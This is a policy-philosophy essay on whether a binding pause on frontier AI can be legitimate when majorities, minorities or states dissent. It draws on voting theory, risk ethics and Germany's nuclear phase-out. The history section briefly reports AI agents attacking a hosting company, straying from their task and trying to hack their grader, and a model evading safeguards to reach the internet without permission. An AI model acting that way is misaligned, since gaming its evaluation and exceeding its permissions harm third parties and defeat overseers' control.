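# The democratic legitimacy of a binding pause on frontier AI development when majorities, minorities or states dissent

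## What a binding pause is and what would make it legitimate

A binding pause on frontier AI is a legal order to stop some work on the most capable artificial intelligence systems, which a government enforces even on companies and people who object. A legislature could pass it as a statute, or several states could agree on it by treaty. An executive could also issue it under emergency powers, which allow action outside ordinary procedure while a grave danger lasts. Supporters fear that such systems could escape human control or help someone kill very large numbers of people. Opponents doubt the danger, fear losing medical and economic benefits, or expect a rival country to carry on alone. People who agree on whether a pause would be wise can still disagree about whether anybody has the right to force it on those who object.

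### Frontier AI, superintelligence and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These systems change every few months. In mid-November 2026, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as new arrivals. A law needs a firmer definition, and lawmakers often base it on computing power. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

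One Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2023, would need roughly 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations at realistic efficiency, and ten thousand of them would need about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above that threshold. A pause set there would therefore cover considerably more than the two or three leading models, so more people would have a reason to object.

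Superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, but campaigners and legislators define it differently. The campaign statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers systems that only "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower bar, and a company could plausibly argue that products already on sale meet it. Someone who votes to ban a machine smarter than all of humanity has not clearly agreed to ban a very good programming assistant as well.

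Catastrophic risk is the chance of grave harm to very many people at once, up to and including human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, with damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be awful, but societies recover from losses of that size, whereas they don't recover from extinction, and perhaps not from a permanent loss of control over their own machines. Most arguments for overriding dissenters rely on the irreversible harms, so it is worth checking which harm each speaker means.

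### Pauses, bans and voluntary halts

A pause differs from a ban, at least on paper, because it has a condition for ending it. That condition can be a date, an event, or somebody's judgement that the danger has passed, but if nobody can meet it, the pause is effectively a ban. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced systems until a new federal department is fully staffed and has set safety rules. According to The Standard's description of the House bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Officials could influence when the pause ends, since those who dislike AI could prolong it by hiring slowly and those who like AI could shorten it by rushing out thin rules.

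Unlike a binding pause, a voluntary halt binds only the company that adopts it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports a second measure: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic owes its competitors no justification for these measures, and the competitors are free to carry on. Amodei wants legislation because, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his argument, voluntary steps by single companies do not get everyone to comply.

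Amodei wants to enact a programme he calls "pacing", which is still not a pause because, he says, it does not mean halting training or technical progress. His proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a rule would bind objectors, so it needs the same kind of justification as a pause, though less of it because it restricts them less.

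### Legitimacy, legality and good policy

Legitimacy in the moral sense is a government's right to impose its decisions. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, it is the belief among the governed that their government has that right. People can be wrong about this, since a skilful campaign can win acceptance for a rule that nobody had the right to make, and the public may angrily reject a fairly made law. Polls measure the belief and are only indirect evidence about the right. Still, a pause that most people reject would need more policing, and heavy policing is itself objectionable. From here on, legitimacy without a qualifier means the moral right.

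Legality is narrower than legitimacy, since an order is legal if it follows the rules in force. President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Suppose he is right, and a later president orders a stop to all frontier training under a broad reading of an old statute. The courts might uphold the order, but people who never saw a debate or a vote could still ask what gave one official the right to decide. The executive branch was already exercising control over this technology in July 2026, when the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

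Whether a pause is legitimate is also a separate question from whether it is good policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. These are reasons to vote against a pause, but they do not show that a legislature that voted for one would lack the right to enforce it against Anthropic. Citizens of a democracy normally have to obey bad laws until they can get them repealed. Similarly, someone who is certain that a pause would save lives would still have to show that she has the right to impose it.

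One objection from November 2026 bears on the right itself. At a DealBook panel, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called for a pause on frontier training. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". If Hodak is right, enforcing a pause would require measures that a free people may refuse regardless of how the vote went. How much surveillance a pause would need depends on its threshold and duration. A site with ten thousand training chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide, and inspectors could monitor it without reading anyone's messages. But as researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer chips, the threshold has to fall and inspections have to spread to ever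 smaller operators. The objection therefore looks weak against a short pause at a high threshold, but considerably stronger against a permanent ban.

### Three kinds of dissent

Minority dissent is opposition from people who lost the vote. A laboratory might testify against a bill in Congress to halt training above some threshold for two years, pay for advertisements, persuade forty of the hundred senators, and still lose. Its engineers could then no longer do what was lawful the week before, and its investors would lose money. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, so the losses could be large. Patients may dissent too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. A patient in that situation who expects AI to speed up research could fear dying because of the delay.

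Majority dissent is opposition from most of the public. A government would override it if, for example, 58 percent of voters rejected a pause in a referendum and the government then ordered one anyway after reading alarming secret test results. Nothing like this has happened. The situation in the United States in autumn 2026 was closer to the reverse. 64 percent of adults told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), but the president refused to slow it. Inaction can also thwart a majority. Most legislation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so 41 senators could block a pause that the other 59 support.

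State dissent is opposition from a government that refuses to join the pause. Suppose forty governments sign a treaty to stop frontier training, but a country with large data centres and its own supply of chips declines. The signatories threaten to cut off its trade, and some discuss harsher measures. Its government has not consented to the treaty, and its citizens had no vote in the elections of any signatory country.

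An argument that settles one of these cases can fail in another. The obvious reply to the outvoted laboratory is majority rule, since the laboratory had its say in a procedure open to both sides and can try again after the next election. In the referendum case, the same reasoning counts against the government, because the majority now opposes the pause. It gives no clear answer for the treaty, because no single electorate includes both the signatories and the country that refused, and simply counting votes across borders would let populous nations rule small ones.

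Arguments from danger apply more widely, but they are weaker in some cases. Suppose that risk imposition, which here means exposing other people to a chance of death they have not agreed to bear, is wrong. A runaway system in the refusing country would threaten its neighbours whatever that country's own voters preferred, so the neighbours have a complaint, but they do not yet have a right to bomb the data centre. An appeal to emergency adds little to the case against the laboratory, since the pause already won the vote. In the referendum case, it has to provide nearly all the justification for the pause. Against the refusing state, it faces objections based on sovereignty and the possibility of war, which could also be a catastrophe.

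Real disputes will combine these cases, because some citizens of a country that rejects the treaty will want the pause, and some laboratories and patients in every country that signs will oppose it.

### From the open letter of 2023 to the end of 2026

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories carried on, and no government imposed a moratorium. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 were too weak to show the failures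 that matter, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He does not think the models of 2026 have this limitation.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published its two-line Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers can do the work safely and control the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of left and right. The institute's website later showed 71,390 signatures.

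The second condition requires public support for ending the prohibition but does not mention it for starting one. The organisers complained, in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent", and an opponent could make the same complaint about a prohibition that nobody had voted for. Supporters would likely reply that wrongly imposing a prohibition differs in kind from wrongly building a superintelligence, because a society can lift a prohibition later but may be unable to undo a superintelligence. That is a strong reply, but it treats waiting as harmless, which it is not for people who are ill now. The 71,390 signatures, some from distinguished people, also represent a very small share of those whom a prohibition would bind.

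Until 2026 this was mostly talk. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, they went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei took the incident seriously because a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have done enormous harm, and he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher then resigned and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the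 internet without permission. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that safety work needed time to keep pace. He asked first for independent evaluators inside each company, then for common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then for coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him, which WLRN calls a rare meeting of minds.

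Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. The only guardrail that AI needs, he wrote, is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow themselves down, but that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Both men are elected officials, so anyone who rests the case for a pause on democratic authority has to give their decisions some weight.

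The administration settled for a voluntary accord on 29 September, in which leading AI companies accepted safety standards and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that when officials met the signatories again on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first compliance review by a board committee by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not require the companies to stop development.

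Calls for an actual halt grew louder in the meantime, including from people close to the companies. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and urged companies to suspend part of their research on new capabilities. He was speaking for himself, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman wrote that society will soon "have to decide how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", but he did not say by what procedure. Casar responded to the essays that evening by calling for a legal ban.

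The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Amodei's plan falls short. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China would allow. They propose pausing research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international deal. If China seemed set on racing regardless, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Their plan could face all three kinds of dissent, because American laboratories would have to obey even if they objected, voters might change their minds over the years, and a foreign government might never agree.

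### Four positions

There are four competing views on when such a pause would be legitimate. The classic democratic view is that a majority that decides by a fair procedure may bind the people it outvotes, including AI laboratories. A second view, which starts from the ethics of imposing risk on others, holds that no majority may risk everyone's lives, so a pause may be owed to the people in danger even if most voters would rather take the chance. A third, more drastic view puts survival before every other task of government and allows rulers to suspend democratic procedure when the threat is grave enough. Critics of that view hold the fourth, that democratic procedure must be kept even in a catastrophe, because rulers who may suspend it on their own judgment of the threat are themselves dangerous.

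## The view that a fair majority may bind a dissenting minority

If Congress votes to halt frontier training for two years, a laboratory that opposed the halt may think the decision is a terrible mistake. The threat of fines gives the laboratory a reason to comply, but it does not give Congress the right to bind it. Defenders of majority rule base that right on the equal standing of the people who disagree, and they also cite two mathematical theorems about voting.

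### An equal say

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano developed the argument from equality in a book and restated it in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He thinks justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. Citizens disagree about what that involves, and each has an interest in having their own judgement respected. A society therefore has to treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see, which he calls public equality. An equal vote achieves this even for the losers, but a ruler who enforced the correct policy would not, because people who thought the policy wrong would see only that somebody else's opinion had counted for more than theirs.

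*Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) argues that a citizen ought to obey a democratic decision because everybody had an equal say, and by disobeying she fails to respect the others as equals. An AI laboratory will object that it knows more about AI than the voters do. It probably does, and legislators should listen to it. But its engineers also own shares in it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how far their financial interests shape their advice. The same problem arises with a safety researcher whose career depends on the danger being real. Giving everyone an equal vote avoids having to decide which of these people deserves the most trust.

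Christiano limits the majority's authority. If an assembly knowingly violates the core of democratic rights, or of liberal rights such as freedom of conscience, association and expression, its decision loses all authority, because it destroys the equality that gave the vote its authority. Even a small violation is enough. If a legislature barred one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, he thinks no majority could be large enough to outweigh the wrong. In *The Constitution of Equality* he adds that authority weakens when the same group loses every time. On this view, a law that stopped training runs could have full authority over AI researchers, but a law that forbade them to criticise the pause would have none. The laboratories can hardly claim to be permanent losers, since no government had ever halted them before.

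Unequal stakes pose a more awkward problem. Christiano thinks equal votes are particularly fitting where people have roughly equal stakes in the outcome. A founder with all her wealth in one AI company has more to lose from a pause than a retired teacher does. If the fear of catastrophe is correct, however, both could lose their lives, which makes their stakes more equal than they are in most legislation. If the fear is mistaken, the pause imposes heavy losses on a few people for no benefit. Voters have to decide without knowing whether the fear is correct, which gives them some reason to share those losses.

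### May's theorem

An equal say does not obviously have to mean simple majority rule. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule gives a result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if two voters exchange their votes, the result stays the same.
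- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so neither option has a head start.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

A vote by 100 senators on a pause illustrates the proof. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. A 50 to 50 vote must be a tie, because if the pause won, neutrality would require it to lose when all the senators switched sides, but the count would still be 50 to 50. Positive responsiveness then means that the pause wins if one opponent switches to supporting it, and still wins if more do, so the rule is majority rule.

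The Senate's 60-vote requirement violates neutrality, one of May's conditions, because it favours existing law. People who distrust coercive laws may want that advantage for the status quo, while people who fear superintelligence may want an advantage for the pause, because a pause is easier to reverse. Both groups can accept May's proof and still reject neutrality, but they must explain to the other side why its votes should count for less.

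The theorem also covers only two options, and a real legislature would have at least three. Suppose a third of its members prefer no pause to a short pause, and a short pause to a ban. Another third prefer a short pause, then a ban, then no pause. The last third want a ban, but would rather have no pause than a short one that costs money and leaves the danger in place. No pause then beats a short pause by two to one, a short pause beats a ban, and a ban beats no pause. If the chamber first chooses between a short pause and a ban, and then votes on the winner against the remaining option, it ends with no pause. If it first chooses between no pause and a short pause, it ends with a ban. The result depends on who sets the order of votes, so supporters of a pause can claim majority authority only if the agenda is fair as well as the count.

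### The jury theorem and shared error

The other theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, concerns whether majorities get things right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a majority vote between two answers and assumes that voters are competent and independent. This means that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more likely.

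If three independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. The gain is greater in larger groups. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 51 percent of the time, their majority is right about 74 percent of the time, and with 10,001 such voters the figure is about 98 percent. But large groups also magnify a slight tendency to error. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 49 percent of the time, their majority is right about 26 percent of the time.

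Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe it as "notoriously violated". Suppose that seven questions in ten are straightforward, and each voter is right 60 percent of the time on these. On the other three, misleading evidence reaches every voter and lowers this to 40 percent. The average voter is then right 54 percent of the time overall. A majority of 1,001 voters gets practically all the straightforward questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 70 percent of the time, and adding a million voters would barely change that. The majority is still right more often than the average voter. This fits the theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann prove in place of Condorcet's, in which large groups are fallible but do better than small ones.

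People seem to share the same errors about AI risk. Voters have read the same few news stories about escaped agents. Experts have read the same papers, many of them have worked for the same companies, and some of the evidence about the newest models comes from the companies that built them. If a standard test misses a dangerous ability, everyone who relies on the test is misled in the same way. Keeping voters apart would not help, because people who shared no evidence would mostly know very little. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a tension between independence and competence.

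Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise two further objections. They write about who should choose the values of AI systems, but both objections also apply to a pause. The first is that experts can use the jury theorem too, by voting among themselves. The second is that the theorem requires an objectively correct answer. The question of whether a given system would escape control has one, even if nobody knows it in advance. There may be no such answer to whether a 2 percent chance of disaster is worth a decade of faster medicine.

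I would not rely much on Condorcet, then. Christiano's argument holds up better here because it works even if the majority is wrong. It requires only that nobody can convince those who disagree that their own judgement deserves more weight.

### What the outvoted can claim

The minority can grant all of this and still argue that some matters, such as freedom of research, are not the majority's to decide. Germany's constitution explicitly protects research, though the American one does not. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, includes the freedom of private pursuits among the liberal rights in Christiano's theory. A mathematician who studies learning algorithms at her desk is engaged in a private pursuit, and a majority would exceed its authority by banning it. A training run that might endanger strangers is not private. Medical researchers already need their subjects' consent,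 and biologists may not keep smallpox at home. Freedom of research therefore rules out a ban on inquiry, but it only limits how a pause on large training runs can be designed. It would require considerable changes to the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose rule against modifying any covered system would also stop a safety researcher who has to alter a large model to find out how it fails.

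The claim that code is speech has a famous precedent. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court withdrew that opinion a few months later to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left governments more room to regulate what code does.

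Bernstein wanted to tell other people how his program worked, whereas a company that runs ten thousand chips for a month isn't communicating with anyone, even though the process starts with code. Publishing a finished model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, falls between the two, because researchers learn from weights but nobody reads them the way they read a program. The speech claim would probably defeat a pause that required researchers to get a licence before publishing papers or training code, but it is a weak objection to a limit on computation.

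Developers' property rights support a claim to compensation better than a claim to exemption from a pause. Developers would still own their chips and buildings, and could use them to run older models or rent them out for weather forecasting. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property that required compensation. The court left room for claims based on how much a particular owner loses and what that owner could reasonably have expected. An unfinished model may be worthless in two years, a heavier loss than a delay in building usually causes a landowner.

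A compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to anyone who reaches it. Only a few rich firms can afford to, but that does not make it unfair, just as the small number of reactor owners does not make nuclear rules unfair. The American constitution forbids bills of attainder, by which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial, but the threshold is not a punishment. The complaint that a pause singles out certain firms becomes serious when its details favour one competitor. If the leading company may go on selling its finished model while the runner-up has to stop a month before completing its own, the pause protects the leader from competition. That is a reason to change the starting date or the exemptions, and perhaps to compensate the runner-up.

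Patients and users have no investment to recover. The lives that might be lost to a delay count heavily in deciding whether to vote for a pause, but they do not remove the legislature's right to decide. Drug regulators hold back treatments for years of trials, and some patients die waiting, yet few people deny that a legislature may require trials. Patients can fairly ask for exemptions for narrow medical systems and for regular review of the pause. Compensation would not work for them because nobody could identify who would have been cured. Users lose less if the pause does not apply to products already released, as appears to be the case in the House bill.

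### The German nuclear phase-out

Germany has already tested most of these claims on another dangerous technology, nuclear power. In 2002, after an agreement with the energy companies, its parliament gave every reactor a remaining quota of electricity, based on an operating life of 32 years. Companies could transfer quotas from older reactors to newer ones. The law set no closing dates, but a reactor had to close once it had used up its quota. After the 2009 election, a new government took a more favorable view of nuclear power, and in autumn 2010 parliament raised the quotas enough to extend operation by an average of 12 years per reactor.

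On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan, and three reactor cores melted down at Fukushima. Within days the German government announced a three-month moratorium, and state authorities ordered the older reactors to stop. A court found one of those orders "formally unlawful" because the state of Hesse had shut down the Biblis plant without consulting its owner, RWE (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). Germany's highest administrative court let that ruling stand (Power Magazine, *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful*). Another company, EnBW, later claimed €261 million over the moratorium and lost, because it had announced in 2011 that it would not seek legal redress (World Nuclear News, *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*).

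The Bundestag then passed a statute on 30 June 2011 by 513 votes to 79, with 8 abstentions (official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1*, 2011). The law withdrew the extra quotas of 2010 and set a final closing date for each reactor, the last at the end of 2022. DW's *Phaseout confirmed* (2011) reports that the Left was the only party to vote against it, and that the Left wanted a faster exit. No party voted on the utilities' side.

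E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and the company that ran the Krümmel plant challenged Germany's nuclear phase-out law in the Federal Constitutional Court. They complained that parliament had interfered with their property and had reversed its own decision within months, although nobody had learned anything new about the safety of German reactors. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the court accepted that there were no new safety findings but still upheld the phase-out. It held that whether to permit a high-risk technology is first of all a political decision, and that parliament may respond to a change in the public's tolerance of risk even without new findings. The court also warned that a mere wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden change of policy that destroys protected investments. It was enough in this case because the law served life and health,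 and because an accident was very unlikely but could cause very extensive damage, which makes assessing the danger especially dependent on politics.

The judges also rejected the claim of expropriation. Under German law, the state expropriates property only if it acquires it for itself or for somebody else, and here nobody had acquired anything. A restriction on use is not expropriation, even if it removes almost all of the property's value. But the restriction must be proportionate, and sometimes it is only proportionate if the state pays compensation.

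The law failed that test in two ways. First, Vattenfall and RWE could no longer use large parts of their 2002 quotas in their own reactors, while E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare. Vattenfall stood to lose about 46,000 gigawatt-hours, roughly 30 percent of its original allocation, and RWE between about 36,000 and 42,000. The judges found no good reason for the difference, and noted that other closing dates could have avoided it without delaying the overall phase-out. Second, parliament had encouraged companies to invest when it extended the reactors' lives, then offered nothing for the investments it made worthless. The court protected spending between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. It required no compensation for the lost 12 years, since the companies had done nothing to earn them.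 The closing dates stayed in force, and parliament had until 30 June 2018 to repair the law.

The remedy took longer, because the amendment Parliament passed in July 2018 never took effect, and in 2020 the court held that the legislature still had not done its duty (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*). In March 2021 the government settled with all four companies for about €2.428 billion, according to the German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* breaks this down into €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON.

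These payments did not cover everything the companies had lost. The German Environment Ministry's *Bericht zu TOP 14* (2021), a report to a parliamentary committee, explains that the court had required an appropriate settlement, not necessarily full value. The ministry paid RWE €33.22 per megawatt-hour for 25.9 million megawatt-hours of unused quota, which accounted for about €860 million of RWE's €880 million. Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* calls the outcome conservative but acceptable. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

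### How far the analogy reaches

The German case resembles an AI pause on the question of a legislature's right to decide. People disagree about a small or unknown chance of enormous harm, the evidence won't settle the disagreement soon, and the legislature has to choose anyway. If the court's 2016 reasoning is sound, laboratories cannot defeat a pause by arguing that its supporters lack proof, or that politicians who praised AI last year have changed their minds. They can insist that the pause treat competitors alike, and they could ask for compensation where a government had urged them to build and then stopped them. The German judges remarked that a formal proposal to change the law may weaken an owner's trust in the existing law. By that standard, the owner of a data centre begun after a pause bill was introduced has a weaker claim than the owner of one begun before.

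The German amounts are harder to apply to an AI pause. A megawatt-hour has a market price, but nobody knows what an untrained model would have earned. Germany's whole settlement was also tiny compared with the sums in this industry, such as the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in a single share sale. Full compensation might cost so much that no legislature could afford a pause, in which case a right to it would amount to a veto for the companies. The German rule avoids this by covering unequal burdens and certain frustrated investments but not hoped-for profits.

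The largest difference is geographical. The companies could not move their reactors abroad, and closing a reactor makes the people near it safer even if France keeps its own running. The court accepted the law for roughly that reason, holding that reducing the risk inside Germany was enough. A domestic AI pause might reduce the risk from domestic laboratories but leave citizens exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere, and it might even speed up that work if the best researchers emigrate. An outvoted laboratory could then argue that the pause restricts it for no benefit. A pause would probably still pass the German court's test, because the judges asked only whether a law could further its aim. I think the objection deserves more moral weight than that court would give it, and that it is much stronger against a long pause by one country than against a short one meant to open negotiations.

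Generating electricity is also not research or speech, so the German case does not resolve claims about either. The decision also applies only one country's constitution. American judges have no general duty to protect investors' trust in existing law, although they consider reasonable expectations when an owner claims that a regulation has taken her property.

### If the majority votes no

The arguments above against the laboratory also apply to the pause's supporters in the referendum case, where 58 percent of voters reject a pause. They had an equal say and lost. If officials impose the pause anyway, they treat their own judgement as worth more than the majority's, as the laboratory would have done by ignoring the law. May's condition of neutrality rules out an exemption for the cautious side. The jury theorem does not justify overriding the vote either, because officials who say that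 the public is wrong more often than right on this question must assume that they already know the answer.

On this view, a government may not impose a pause that the majority has rejected. It may publish its evidence and hold another vote, and citizens who fear for their lives may campaign for as long as they like. Opinion polls for or against a pause do not override a vote. If most people tell pollsters they want a pause but their elected legislature votes it down, the legislature's decision stands until voters replace its members, provided the elections and voting rules were fair.

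Christiano holds that a majority loses its authority when it violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, but this does not obviously help people who voted for a pause and lost. Voters who decline to stop a private company from training a model have not silenced anyone or taken away anyone's vote. Anyone who wants to override them must also show that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death that their neighbours have voted to accept.

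## The view that a risk to everyone's life limits what a majority may choose

Suppose again that 58 percent of voters reject a pause. They have accepted a danger for themselves and, by winning, for the other 42 percent, every child in the country and several billion foreigners. Defenders of majority rule consider this legitimate if the vote was fair. Other philosophers deny that a majority has this power. They argue that a voter can waive her own protection against a deadly risk but not her neighbour's.

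### The argument in five steps

1. Whoever develops a system that might kill everyone exposes everyone to a chance of death.
2. Most of those people never agreed to this.
3. Each person has a right that others not endanger her in this way. Anyone who wants an exception has to justify it to her, and it is not enough that the world gains on balance.
4. A majority's wish for the benefits does not provide that justification, because the people who want the benefits are not the only ones who may die.
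5. Until somebody provides it, nobody may build the system. Building therefore needs authorization, but stopping does not, since stopping leaves people as safe as they already were.

The third step draws on *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), in which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could fix it but would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Venting the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. By standard risk analysis, the manager should send the repairman, because that would cause 0.9 deaths on average and venting would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse, because fewer expected deaths do not show that the plan is fair to the repairman.

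Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He considers five rules for when it is overridden. The first permits a risk if the total benefit outweighs it, but this would sacrifice the repairman. The second requires that the benefit to the exposed person outweigh the risk to her, which would forbid strangers to drive through her town. The third therefore allows shared practices such as driving, in which people expose one another to the same risk and she gains overall. The fourth extends this to exchanges of different risks, so she may have to tolerate fumes from one factory while people elsewhere tolerate fumes from another whose products she uses. But a society could satisfy the fourth rule while giving all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that gained almost nothing. The fifth rule therefore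 permits a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Frontier AI fits this rule awkwardly. The risk of extinction is equal, since an AI company's founder would die along with everyone else. The benefits are less equal. The founder may become a billionaire, while a farmer in Malawi may get better medicine some years later. The farmer also does nothing that exposes the founder to a comparable risk. The rule could still permit a frontier programme with a very small risk and widely shared gains, even if the farmer never consented.

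In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies these ideas to AI developers. He compares them to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing his passengers. Unlike the developers, the driver asks his passengers first. In 2023 Amodei put the risk of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, and he continued to build it. Hansson reports that regulators and analysts most often propose disregarding a lethal risk only if it is below one in 100,000 or one in a million. Amodei's lower figure is ten thousand times the higher of these limits.

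Other recent work also raises the question of authorization. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that AI safety research skips the prior question of whether anybody should build general machine intelligence at all. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines the document in which Anthropic sets out its principles for its Claude models, and distinguishes transparency from democratic authorization, since a company that explains its choices thoughtfully has still made them by itself. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that a large share of AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act maximizes total wellbeing, and that their beliefs are far from representative of the population. If that is true, the people who now decide how much risk to take would be unrepresentative of those who bear it.

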